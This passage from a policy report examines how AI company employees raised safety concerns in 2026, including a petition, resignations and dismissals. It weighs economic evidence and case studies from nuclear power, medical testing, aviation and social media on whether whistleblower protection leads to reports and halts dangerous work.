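The signatories wanted the option to slow down later, with help from a third party, but did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they were concerned about how the technology was advancing but did not want a pause.

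Signing was also fairly safe, because company leaders signed too, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, chief research officer and head of safety. Both companies endorsed the petition. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a statement in which OpenAI wrote that the world may one day need to pace AI development. Wang, who had coined the term "pacing", signed nine weeks before OpenAI fired her, and nobody has suggested that her signature was the reason.

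Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories (about 24%) withheld their names, compared with six of 13 (about 46%) in the 2024 open letter on the right to warn. Staff have probably become more willing to express concern openly, but the comparison exaggerates the change because only the 2024 signatories accused their employers of recklessness.

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* describes several objections from critics. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote that the companies "could just stop". This is a fair challenge to Amodei, who can order a pause, but not to an engineer who can only resign. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down. Other critics suspected the companies of seeking rules that would keep out competitors. The signatories answered Sinofsky and Catalini that no company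 or country will slow down alone, so governments have to make a joint slowdown possible.

Staff had used a similar approach earlier in 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging limits on military uses of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. They accused officials of trying to divide the companies by making each one fear that the others would give in. They wanted staff at each company to know where the others stood.

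It is unclear whether the July petition affected any company's schedule. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Sam Altman saying that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to prepare. He also said that the Hugging Face incident had forced OpenAI to pause training. The petition did help make slowing down a respectable position inside companies that had been racing each other, which could make a later pause easier to propose.

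### Resignations and moves to METR

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed the petition, resigned in early September. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, he warned that AI could cause human extinction and said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. NPR reported that the Hugging Face hack contributed to his decision to resign. By 9 October, an "Anthropic whistleblower", presumably Coxon, had repeated the warning in testimony, according to the title of a CBS News video.

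Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that several colleagues who stayed at Anthropic endorsed Coxon's concerns. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing there, publicly put his personal estimate of the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he judged current models to be low-risk. Anthropic does not appear to have punished any of them.

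By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

Other departures are weaker evidence of protest. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists four people who had left safety or ethics posts at OpenAI by mid-August, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics. It does not report that any of them left over a safety dispute, and the company was also reorganising its alignment teams.

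Joe Benton of Anthropic and Josh Engels of Google left to join METR. People who make this move stop building frontier models but can still use what they know about them, within their confidentiality agreements. If METR sends them to examine an AI company, they may again see information that most outsiders can't.

On 8 October, the day the dismissed researchers published their letter, Yoshua Bengio urged people who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. If many did, the companies would lose skilled researchers and some credibility, but also employees who might object to a dangerous launch or tell a regulator about it. Whistleblower protection has roughly the opposite effect, since it makes staying and complaining less risky. Bengio's approach would probably slow development more than whistleblower protection only if many people left together, including some the companies could not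 easily replace. No such walkout appears to have happened.

Individual researchers still have some of that power. Pay packages for the most sought-after have reached hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Curi. Companies willing to pay that much to hire researchers have good reason to listen to them before they leave. An OpenAI investor said that AI chief executives have to put safety first and accept regulation to keep their best staff.

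### What the companies changed

The clearest change was in the access both companies gave outside evaluators. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had given METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, six days of access, which critics said was too little. In September, Anthropic promised METR more access. On 12 September, a few days after Coxon's resignation became public, Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

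On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to place assessors inside the company. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

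Staff pressure probably helped bring this about. NPR describes Altman's promise as a response to the summer's safety concerns, which came from the hacks as well as from people like Coxon. The White House was pressing for the same thing. On 29 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed an accord in which AI companies promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. President Trump called its commitments "morally binding", but they have no legal force.

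Because the dismissals came two days after the accord, Koch and his co-authors accused OpenAI of promising to share information with evaluators and then firing people for doing it. OpenAI denies firing them for that. The three researchers had feared that the company would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. The November agreement shows that it did not, although their letter may have made it harder for OpenAI to back out.

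Embedded evaluators could do some of what whistleblowers do. They can see internal models, their careers do not depend on the company, and an employee may be able to speak to them without breaking a confidentiality rule. But neither announcement gives them the power to halt a training run or a launch, and SB 53 does not list them among the people a covered employee can safely report to. An employee who told an embedded METR evaluator more than the agreement allowed might be in much the same position as Korbak.

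Staff also influenced the companies' politics. Employees told Curi that they had helped to move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, an independent auditing bill in California. Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company's positions depended on what it saw in its own technology, but a source close to the Trump administration complained that the researchers had "neutered" the company. If audits become compulsory, they could slow releases for years to come, so the staff's influence on policy may affect the pace of development more than any single objection to a launch.

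There is less evidence that public acts by staff changed a release date. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns, but they did so internally, with test results. In November, Mills reported for Axios that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model in-house does not make it safe. Neither company announced a new pause in response to the story.

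None of these public acts depended on whistleblower law. Coxon and Robinson had already resigned, so their employers could no longer fire them. Most of the people who signed the July petition worked for Anthropic or OpenAI, both of which had endorsed it, and Axios's sources were anonymous. The three OpenAI researchers had none of these protections when the company questioned them, and they lost their jobs.

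Most of the people who spoke safely expressed opinions, whereas OpenAI accused the three researchers of mishandling confidential information. Legal protection matters most for people who disclose confidential evidence, such as test results and incident records.

### Whether the dismissals silenced colleagues

The dismissed researchers say that OpenAI made their former colleagues afraid to speak, and Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups "could be next". The researchers were in a good position to hear from colleagues, but they also had an interest in showing that the dismissals had done harm. No survey of OpenAI staff from before and after 1 October appears to be public.

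People kept talking after the dismissals. In the November story, which Axios published less than eight weeks later, Mills's sources described the abilities of the two companies' unreleased models, some of the most sensitive information either has.

That does not refute the researchers' claim, because the number of employees with serious concerns had probably grown. Suppose that 100 employees had such concerns before the summer and 20% of them spoke to someone outside. If the incidents raised the number with concerns to 400 and the dismissals cut the share who spoke to 10%, then 40 people would speak, twice as many as before, even though each worried employee had become half as likely to do so.

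The dismissals may also have changed how employees raise concerns. A worried employee can still talk to a journalist anonymously, and may think this safer than talking openly with an outside researcher whose name could turn up in a search of the employee's phone. Journalists can create public pressure, but they are usually less able than specialists to judge whether a training method is dangerous or to suggest a fix. If staff have become more cautious, the greatest loss is probably of informal technical conversations with researchers, which outsiders would never have known about.

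## Statistical studies of whistleblower protection in other industries

SB 53 is less than a year old and covers only a handful of companies, so nobody can yet test its effects statistically. Economists have studied the effects of similar rules at thousands of factories, hospitals and listed companies. Most of these studies are about accounting fraud, but workplace accidents are more like AI risk, because the harm is physical and managers can often prevent it by spending time and money.

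### How a comparison of states works

American employers can normally fire a worker for any reason or none. California's courts made an exception in 1959. Under this "public policy exception", a worker can sue an employer that fires them for obeying the law or refusing to break it. Courts extended it in 1973 to workers who claim compensation for an injury, and in 1981 to whistleblowers. The number of states recognising the exception grew from one (California) in 1970 to 42 by 1990.

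Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2024), in *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, used this gradual spread to measure the exception's effect on accident rates. They used a method called difference-in-differences, comparing the change in accident rates in states that adopted the exception with the change in states that had not. This accounts for the fact that American workplaces were getting safer anyway and that some states have more dangerous industries. The figures in this table are invented.

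| State | Serious accidents per million workers, before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts the exception | 10 | 7.8 | −22% |
| Does not adopt it | 20 | 18 | −10% |

If the first state had followed the second state's trend, its rate would have fallen by 10%, to 9. It fell to 7.8, which is 13% below 9, so the estimated effect of the exception is a 13% reduction.

This reasoning fails if the first state was going to improve faster anyway. Johnson and colleagues found no sign that accidents in adopting states were already falling faster before the change. The timing of the change also depended partly on luck, since judges could create the exception only when a suitable case reached them. They also checked fatal injuries outside work, which a rule about firing should not affect, and found no change.

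The exception reduced serious accidents by an estimated 11–13%, close to the invented figure, and the estimate from separate records of workplace deaths was nearly the same. The effect appeared within a year and lasted at least five years. On routine inspections outside construction, the total severity of the violations found was about 13.5% lower, which suggests that employers had removed real hazards.

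The study's main weakness as evidence about whistleblower protection is that the exception also protects injured workers who claim compensation, and the study cannot fully separate the two effects. Some states also passed statutes specifically for whistleblowers. These reduced accidents by about 8% in the simplest comparison, but the result weakened or disappeared in some other versions of the analysis.

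The statutes worked better where workers could win punitive damages, which are meant to punish the employer and can far exceed the worker's losses. This suggests that SB 53 may work less well, because it does not specify punitive damages. A fired worker in California may be able to seek them under the older exception, but that is harder if the danger they reported did not involve a violation of the law.

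### Whether protection produces more reports

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that after large increases in unemployment benefits, workers filed more safety complaints with the regulator, which also recorded more violations and penalties. Higher benefits reduce the harm an employer can do by firing someone.

Benefits might have risen when workplaces were becoming more dangerous for other reasons. But the effect was concentrated in firms where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations, as one would expect if fear had been keeping workers quiet.

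Workers may also stay silent because they do not know where to report or doubt that anyone will act. In *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, Heese and Leonelli (2025) studied press releases from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator. OSHA issued a press release only when a penalty exceeded a certain amount, so Heese and Leonelli could compare counties where it had publicised a violation with counties in the same state where the penalty was too small to publicise.

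After a press release, tips about nearby workplaces in the same industry rose by about 15%, though the effect faded after six months. The 554 releases in the sample produced roughly 460 extra tips and 205 extra inspections, or about 45 inspections for every 100 tips. This is a rare estimate of how often a recipient acts on a report. The inspection rate would probably be lower for AI, because OSHA has inspectors who routinely visit workplaces, and an unguarded machine is easier to assess than a model's ability to help with a weapon.

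Heese and Leonelli also report fewer injuries, but that result needs caution because their preliminary draft gives a total of 191 fewer injuries, while the formula printed beside it gives about two. The total would be right if the 0.48% in the formula should be 48%. The arithmetic for tips and inspections is correct.

Their results suggest that California could cheaply encourage whistleblower reports by publicising cases in which it acted on them. The Attorney General's yearly reports, which begin in 2027, might do this if they describe any outcomes. The effect in the OSHA study came from press releases that news outlets covered, so the yearly reports would probably achieve little if nobody read them.

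According to *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide*, making complaints riskier appears to make workplaces less safe because it deters workers from complaining.

A right to sue does not necessarily make workers feel safe. Heese and Leonelli cite a review of 677 retaliation complaints. Only 2% ended in a ruling for the employee, though others may have ended in settlements. In a survey by Leonelli, 59% of respondents believed that their identity would be revealed even if they reported anonymously. Employees of AI companies may have the same doubts about their companies' anonymous hotlines.

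### Who exposes wrongdoing

Insiders are an important source of information about fraud, but outsiders expose most publicly known cases. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined all reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of the 216 cases, more than any other group, according to Whistleblowers Blog's *University of Chicago researcher finds whistleblowers are best detectors of fraud* (2010). Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5%, and the SEC exposed only 6.6%.

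The sample leaves out frauds that nobody exposed. If insiders often knew about those and kept quiet, their potential contribution is larger than 17%.

Employees matter more in workplace safety. They prompt more than half of OSHA's inspections, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Racial Disparities Affect the Processing of Whistleblower Complaints* (2025). This is probably because investors can study a company's accounts from outside but cannot see a broken guard rail. An unreleased AI model is also hard to inspect from outside, although a victim can still discover an accident, as Hugging Face did.

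Insiders may also help regulators act sooner. In *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, Call, Martin and colleagues (2018) found that when a whistleblower was involved, regulators began proceedings sooner and penalties were higher. This could be partly because people are more willing to come forward when the evidence is already strong. Still, an earlier start would be valuable because AI development moves quickly.

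### Whether companies behave better

Companies seem to become more careful after an employee accuses them. In *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting*, Wilde compared accused companies with similar ones that faced no allegation. For at least two years after the year of the allegation, the accused companies reported their finances more accurately and avoided tax less aggressively. Wilde suggested in Newswise's *Whistleblowers make a difference* that a complaint makes managers aware that regulators may look at them more closely.

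POGO's *Whistleblowing linked to decrease in financial misconduct* describes a study of 317 public companies whose employees had complained of retaliation between 2003 and 2010. The sample therefore leaves out companies that listened to whistleblowers and did not punish them. Some of the decrease in misconduct may also be a return to normal, since employees are most likely to complain when a company is behaving unusually badly.

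Berger and Lee asked whether companies behave better merely because someone might report them. The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 federal law, introduced rewards for people who report securities fraud to the SEC. It applied to all listed companies at almost the same time, leaving no obvious comparison group.

They avoided this problem by using state False Claims Acts, which reward people who expose fraud against a state. State pension funds own shares in many companies, so a company that falsifies its accounts may be defrauding a state. Once a state passed such an act, employees of companies in its pension fund's portfolio could earn rewards for reporting accounting fraud, while employees of other companies could not.

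In a thesis that used the same approach, Lee found that exposure to one of these acts reduced the probability of accounting fraud by 7%. Companies that had not been exposed to a state act improved more when the SEC introduced its rewards. Their scores on a measure of fraud risk fell by up to 22%, according to Chicago Booth's *Do whistleblowing laws work*.

This is the best evidence that the prospect of a report changes behaviour before anyone makes one. However, the risk score estimates the chance of fraud from a company's accounts, so it could fall without any change in actual fraud. The laws also paid people to report, so the results do not show what a ban on retaliation would achieve on its own.

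Falling share prices help explain why managers care about whistleblowing. *Whistle-Blowing*, a study of employees' allegations of financial misdeeds, found that share prices fell by an average of 2.8%, relative to the market, over the five days around the announcement. For a hypothetical company worth $500 billion, that would be a loss of $14 billion, far more than any likely fine under SB 53. But investors might react less to news that a model is dangerous, since news of false accounts lowers a share price partly by revealing that reported profits were never real.

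### Financial rewards

Under the federal False Claims Act, a successful whistleblower usually receives 15–30% of the money the government recovers. The SEC pays 10–30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. Dyck and colleagues found that rewards helped expose frauds against the government without the increase in frivolous lawsuits that critics often warn of.

The economist Jetson Leder-Luis studied whistleblower cases involving Medicare, the federal health insurance programme that mainly serves older Americans. According to Whistleblower.law's *New Economic Study*, Leder-Luis estimated that cases which recovered $1.9 billion in settlements deterred almost $19 billion in spending. The estimate comes from four groups of cases that Leder-Luis chose to study, so the average case may deter much less.

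Neither SB 53 nor the AI Whistleblower Protection Act offers a reward, and rewards like those in existing schemes might not tempt many AI staff. In *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos studied up to 1,168 people who had filed False Claims Act lawsuits and estimated the expected reward at about $140,000, which is three months' pay for the median Anthropic engineer.

Paying whistleblowers a share of the fine would probably do little in AI unless lawmakers also raised the fines. A reward of 30% of SB 53's maximum penalty would be $300,000, or six months' pay for an engineer who earns about $600,000 a year and might be risking much more than the reward in equity. If the penalty were 3% of annual revenue, even a 10% reward would be $150 million at a company with $50 billion in revenue.

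A share of a fine also rewards people only for reporting violations, so a tester who warned about a lawful but dangerous training run would earn nothing. Worse, someone who wanted a large reward might wait until the company had done something that carried a large penalty. A fixed payment for useful warnings would avoid both problems, though officials would have to decide which warnings were useful.

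### Company hotlines

The best data on internal reporting come from a firm that runs hotlines for other companies. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million of the firm's reports, from more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with greater hotline use had fewer major lawsuits and paid less to settle them, according to FCPA Compliance Report's *Advantages of a whistleblower hotline*. They were also more profitable, and their staff made fewer reports to outside authorities.

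A large number of internal reports may therefore mean that staff trust the hotline and managers fix problems early, rather than that the company is badly run. But the study does not show that hotlines caused the better results, since a well-managed company could have both a trusted hotline and few lawsuits.

If the same pattern holds in AI, a good internal channel might replace some long outside investigations with short delays inside the company. The higher profits are also weak evidence that internal reports don't bring work to a standstill. However, many complaints to company hotlines concern problems such as harassment and expenses, which managers can resolve without delaying a product. A warning about a frontier model is more likely to threaten a launch date, and managers may be less willing to act on it.

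### Job protection and patents

The closest available evidence suggests that protecting employees may speed up innovation. *Wrongful discharge laws and innovation* (Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian, 2014) studied the public policy exception and two other legal limits on firing. It compared patents from 5,698 American companies between 1971 and 1999, using differences in when states adopted the rules.

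In their theory, an employee who spends years on a risky idea may fear that the company will fire them once the idea works, to avoid sharing the profits. In one lawsuit, two video-game developers alleged that their employer, Activision, had fired them weeks before it owed them royalties on a game with sales of over $1 billion. Laws that make such firings harder would give employees more reason to work on ambitious projects.

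The good-faith exception, which forbids firing someone in bad faith, had the largest effect. It increased the number of patents by about 12% and citations to those patents, a rough measure of their importance, by about 19%. The increase began two years after a state adopted the rule and was clear only in industries that patent heavily.

OpenAI's former threat to cancel vested equity could have discouraged effort in a similar way, so ending it might have made OpenAI slightly more productive while also letting former staff speak.

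The public policy exception, which is closer to whistleblower protection, increased patents by an estimated 6.7%, but the figures in Acharya and colleagues' 2012 version are consistent with a true effect anywhere from almost zero to about 14%. In a simpler analysis without most of the control variables, the effect on patents was not statistically significant. It is safer to conclude that the exception did not noticeably reduce patenting than that it increased it.

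*Labor Laws and Innovation*, by the same economists, found that stricter dismissal laws also led to more innovation within countries. No published study appears to measure the effect of whistleblower laws themselves on research output.

Patents are a poor measure of how fast AI develops. Companies keep many of their training methods secret, and a patent count would not reveal a six-week pause. Most of the inventions in these studies posed little danger to the public, so whistleblowers would have had few reasons to delay them. The results are evidence against the idea that job protection makes researchers less productive, but they provide little evidence of how much delay a report about a dangerous model would cause.

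### What carries over to AI companies

The finding most likely to apply to AI is that people report more when retaliation costs them less. But that finding comes from workers with much less money than AI engineers, who would need far more financial protection. An increase in unemployment benefits would make almost no difference to someone who could lose $1 million in equity.

The evidence that employers respond to the threat of reports is harder to apply to AI companies. Fraud is already illegal, and workplace inspectors have detailed rules to enforce, but a report about AI may concern a danger that breaks no law. The comparison is closer in the EU, where ignoring a serious risk may break the AI Act.

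Another difference is that few researchers at the leading AI companies appear to belong to a union. Johnson and colleagues found that the public policy exception reduced accidents much more at unionised workplaces, probably because unions help workers learn about and use their rights. Groups such as the AI Whistleblower Initiative can advise workers but cannot bargain with an employer.

AI company employees in California already have some of the protection that these studies measured, because the state's courts adopted both the public policy exception and the good-faith exception decades ago. OpenAI and Anthropic should already have any safety or innovation benefit from those rules, and SB 53 can only add to it.

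The small number of companies would make even a substantial effect hard to detect. If the leading developers had a combined 20 serious incidents a year (an invented figure), a 13% reduction would prevent two or three. Chance alone would often change the total by four or five from year to year.

A study inside one company might be more informative. SB 53 gave covered employees new rights in January 2026 but gave other staff much less protection, so a company could compare how often each group raised serious concerns before and after that date. If reports from covered employees rose more, the law might be the reason. The Hugging Face incident complicates the comparison at OpenAI because it probably alarmed safety staff more than others, but it could not have affected reports from the first six months of 2026, which came before it. The companies have records of these reports and the dates of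 any tests or launches they postponed after one.

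## Cases in other industries where an insider's report did or did not stop work

Individual cases with known dates can show how long a report delayed a project, which statistical studies cannot do, although they can estimate how protection affects accident rates. In the four American cases below, the people who received the reports differed widely in their power to stop work.

### Nuclear power: Millstone

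Northeast Utilities ran three reactors at the Millstone plant in Waterford, Connecticut. According to Time's *Nuclear Warriors*, George Galatis, a senior engineer at the company, asked a colleague in March 1992 how Unit 1 was refuelled. Workers routinely moved all of the reactor's hot fuel into a cooling pool at once, although the plant's safety analysis treated moving a third of it as normal. A consultant later warned that the pool could boil if its main cooling system failed.

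Galatis spent more than three years raising the problem inside the company. Two consulting firms and a retired official of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, agreed with him. Managers set up task forces but did not improve the cooling system. The NRC's project manager for Unit 1 knew from June 1993 that the practice was a problem, and Time reported that he did not tell his superiors.

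On 21 August 1995, Galatis and a citizens' group, We the People, petitioned the NRC to suspend Unit 1's licence for 60 days. They also asked it to reject a licence amendment that would let the company keep moving all the fuel at once. By then the company had promised the cooling improvements Galatis wanted. The NRC approved the amendment on 9 November, 11 weeks after the petition (Taylor, 1996, *Staff Actions Regarding Operation of Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 1*).

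The NRC changed its position within weeks. Its Inspector General, who investigates the agency itself, found that NRC staff had known about the refuelling practice without realising that it might break the rules. On 30 November, the chairman wrote to Senator Joseph Lieberman about the findings (NRC (1995)). On 13 December, 16 weeks after the petition, the NRC told the company that before restarting Unit 1 it must explain how it would comply with its licence.

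Unit 1 had already shut on 4 November for planned refuelling. The company itself shut Unit 2 in February 1996 and Unit 3 in March, after finding faults in safety equipment, according to *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3* (Callan, 1998). In June, the NRC ruled that none of the three could restart without its commissioners' approval.

Unit 3 produced power again in July 1998, after about 27 months offline. Unit 2 began powering up on 14 May 1999, according to NEAC, a Connecticut advisory council, after almost 39 months offline. Unit 1 never reopened.

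Galatis deserves only part of the credit for these shutdowns. In its final decision on his petition, *Northeast Nuclear Energy Company, Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 1* (1999), the NRC wrote that its follow-up to the petition "led, in part" to the discovery of many places where the plants did not match their approved designs. The company had to correct these discrepancies before any reactor could restart.

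The NRC also rejected much of his original complaint. It decided that routinely moving all the fuel deserved no penalty and said it encouraged the practice. But it cited the company for moving fuel too soon after shutdown and for giving the agency incomplete information. So a report can contribute to a long delay even if its main claim is partly wrong, because investigators may find other problems.

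The NRC refused to let idle Millstone reactors restart, but it never ordered a running one to stop during this episode. Refusing a restart is easier because the company has to prove that it is ready, and every unanswered question prolongs the shutdown. The NRC can act faster than it did at Millstone. In 1987, about a week after hearing that control-room operators slept on duty, it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down.

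### Retaliation as a reason to keep a plant shut

Federal law had protected nuclear workers from retaliation since 1978, but many at Millstone did not feel protected. About two dozen had claimed in recent years that the company fired or demoted them for raising safety concerns, and the NRC had fined the company in two cases. According to a 1996 company document obtained by Time, 38% of employees did not trust management enough to raise concerns willingly.

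Some of the pressure came from colleagues. Before a public meeting about the plant, a senior vice-president warned employees that antinuclear activists wanted to close it and eliminate 2,500 jobs. A co-worker with a daughter told Galatis that he was taking food out of her mouth (Time). A ban on retaliation by employers does little about hostility from co-workers, which could also arise at an AI company if a report threatened the value of employees' shares.

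In October 1996, the NRC made the treatment of whistleblowers a condition of restarting the reactors. The company had to produce a plan for handling employees' safety concerns without retaliation and hire an independent organisation to oversee it. Callan reports that the company began carrying out the plan in February 1997 and had largely finished by January 1998. The overseer interviewed employees twice to check whether conditions had improved.

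The order may have added little time to the shutdown, since engineers were repairing the plants at the same time. But it gave managers a much stronger reason to protect staff than a lawsuit by one fired engineer would, because they could not sell electricity from the reactors until the NRC was satisfied. A similar rule for AI would let a regulator block a launch or a training run until the company had a reporting channel that its staff trusted, a power that SB 53 gives no official.

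The Millstone case led the NRC to review refuelling at all US nuclear plants. It found that nine sites, with 15 reactors, needed to change their practices or licensing documents. It gave them until their next refuelling to comply, so most of the industry could correct the same kind of problem without a long shutdown.

### Medical testing: Theranos

Theranos, a Californian company founded by Elizabeth Holmes, claimed it could run accurate blood tests on a few drops from a finger. Its own device, the Edison, repeatedly failed quality checks. According to Nguyen (2025), employees told Holmes and the company's president, Sunny Balwani, about the failures, but the two dismissed their concerns or blamed something other than the device. Nguyen's opinion for the appeal court, *USA v. Holmes*, upheld Holmes's and Balwani's fraud convictions.

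Two of the employees who objected, Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz, left Theranos in spring 2014. Shultz, whose grandfather sat on the board, had complained under a false name to New York State's health department about how the company handled proficiency tests, which check a laboratory's accuracy. An official replied that the conduct he described would break the rules. But New York did not control the laboratory's federal certificate, and the company kept testing patients.

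In September 2015, Cheung wrote to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that certifies medical laboratories. Its inspectors visited the Theranos laboratory in Newark, California, unannounced that autumn and finished their on-site work on 20 November.

Her letter was only one of the reasons for the inspection. CMS's *Proposed Sanctions* (2016), a letter to the company, calls the inspection a "recertification and complaint survey", which suggests that it combined a routine renewal with a response to at least one complaint. CMS's letter does not name the complainant. The Food and Drug Administration had also inspected Theranos between 25 August and 16 September, according to Dark Daily. The Wall Street Journal, which used Shultz as a source, published its first exposé on 15 October, while the CMS inspection was still under way.

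CMS then took several months to act:

- On 25 January 2016, it told Theranos that problems in the laboratory put patients in "immediate jeopardy" and gave the company ten days to respond, which it later extended.
- On 18 March, it rejected the company's response and proposed sanctions.
- On 7 July, Theranos announced that CMS was revoking the laboratory's certificate and banning Holmes from running a laboratory for at least two years, as Kokalitcheva (2016) reported in *Theranos CEO Elizabeth Holmes Banned From Operating a Lab*.

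The revocation came just under ten months after Cheung's letter. It was due to take effect after 60 days, and appeals could have delayed it further (KQED). However, Theranos agreed to stop testing patients in Newark in the meantime, according to The Next Web (2016). The company closed its remaining laboratories that October and dissolved in 2018.

As at Millstone, the regulator did not confirm everything insiders had alleged. Theranos pointed out in a statement that CMS had made no finding on the alleged cheating in proficiency tests, or on a claim that an employee had deleted quality-control data. The company had an obvious interest in stressing this, but CMS could revoke the certificate for faults its own inspectors had documented, without settling those questions.

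The sanctions covered Theranos's laboratory but not its research. The company stressed that the CMS review had not covered its technology (FDAnews' *CMS Imposes Sanctions on Theranos; Bans CEO from Lab for Two Years*), and it kept developing a new device after its laboratories closed. A regulator that controlled only the release of AI models would likewise leave companies free to keep developing them.

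Theranos collapsed partly because its product did not work as advertised. Its most important partner, the pharmacy chain Walgreens, ended the partnership in June 2016, before the revocation. An AI company with a dangerous but very capable model would probably keep its customers and return to the market once it had satisfied the regulator.

### Aviation: Boeing

In January 2024, Sam Salehpour, a quality engineer at Boeing, told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that workers assembling the company's 787 Dreamliner had not properly filled gaps between sections of the fuselage, which he said could make the aircraft wear out early. The New York Times published his account on 9 April, and he testified to a Senate subcommittee eight days later.

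The FAA had more direct control over Boeing's work than CMS had over Theranos's research. It certifies Boeing's designs and factories, and at the time its own inspectors had to approve every new 787 before delivery. The FAA investigated Salehpour's claims but does not appear to have halted production or deliveries because of them. In 2025 Boeing raised 787 production from five aircraft a month to seven.

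Boeing denied that the aircraft was unsafe and said that it had put a 787 airframe through the equivalent of 165,000 flights without finding fatigue. The company had already stopped delivering 787s between May 2021 and August 2022 while it corrected faults that included gaps like those Salehpour reported, and the FAA had then approved its plan for inspecting and repairing them. To stop production over Salehpour's report, the FAA would have had to decide that this approval was a mistake. There is no public sign that a whistleblower's report to the FAA caused the 2021 halt in deliveries.

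The FAA restricted Boeing in January 2024 because of an accident, not because of Salehpour's report. On 5 January, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. The next day, the FAA grounded 171 aircraft of that type, most of them for about three weeks. On 24 January, it capped 737 MAX production at 38 aircraft a month, a limit that lasted until October 2025. Salehpour's report concerned a different model, but the measures are easy to credit to him because he also went to the FAA that January.

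Even the limit of 38 aircraft a month may have had little effect on Boeing's output. For most of the 21 months, Boeing was building fewer than that anyway, partly because of a strike and its own efforts to improve quality.

An earlier warning at Boeing had also failed to stop work. In June 2018, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory near Seattle, urged the head of the 737 programme to halt production because exhausted workers were making mistakes. After a 737 MAX crashed that October, Pierson wrote to the chief executive and then to the board. A second crash in March 2019 brought the death toll to 346, and the FAA grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months.

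Investigators identified faulty flight-control software as the main cause, rather than the factory problems Pierson had described, so a halt in 2018 might not have prevented the crashes. But his case resembles OpenAI's in 2026, when executives rejected a warning from staff and paused work only after an accident.

A later report by a Boeing employee got a quicker result. In April 2024, after the employee noticed an irregularity and told a manager, Boeing told the FAA that some workers might have skipped a required test on the 787 and recorded it as complete. The FAA opened an investigation and Boeing rechecked aircraft still in the factory, but production continued. Salehpour's case alone therefore makes reporting at Boeing look less effective than it was, although neither report led to a known shutdown.

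### Social media: Instagram Kids

In 2021 Facebook (now Meta) was developing a version of Instagram for children under 13. Frances Haugen, a product manager, copied thousands of pages of internal documents before she left that spring. She gave them to The Wall Street Journal and sent complaints to the SEC, the securities regulator.

On 14 September, the Journal reported that Facebook's own researchers had found that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. Thirteen days later, Facebook paused work on Instagram Kids. It does not appear to have launched the product in the five years since.

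Nobody who received the documents could stop Instagram Kids, and Facebook did not need a licence to launch it. The SEC could investigate whether the company had misled investors, and Congress could ask questions. In May, before the documents became public, forty-four state and territorial attorneys general had urged the company to abandon the plan, but it had carried on.

The leak therefore probably caused the pause, although other pressures were growing. A Senate hearing on children's safety was due three days later. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, still defended the idea and said the company wanted time to consult parents, experts and policymakers.

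Facebook also lost no users or revenue by pausing Instagram Kids, because the product had not launched. The main Instagram app, which the leaked research was about, stayed open to teenagers throughout. The case is better evidence that publicity can stop a planned extra product than that it can stop a company's main business. For an AI company, postponing a chatbot for children would be a closer parallel than halting the training of its best model.

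### Does control of a licence explain the results?

The table compares the four main reports. It counts time from the insider's report to an outside authority or, for Instagram Kids, from publication.

| Case | What the insider reported | Main recipient | Power to stop work | Time to action | Length of stoppage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millstone | Unsafe refuelling | NRC | Could suspend the licence or forbid a restart | 16 weeks to the first restart condition | About 27 months (Unit 3), almost 39 months (Unit 2), permanent (Unit 1) |
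| Theranos | Unreliable blood tests | CMS | Could revoke the laboratory's certificate | Just under ten months to revocation | Permanent |
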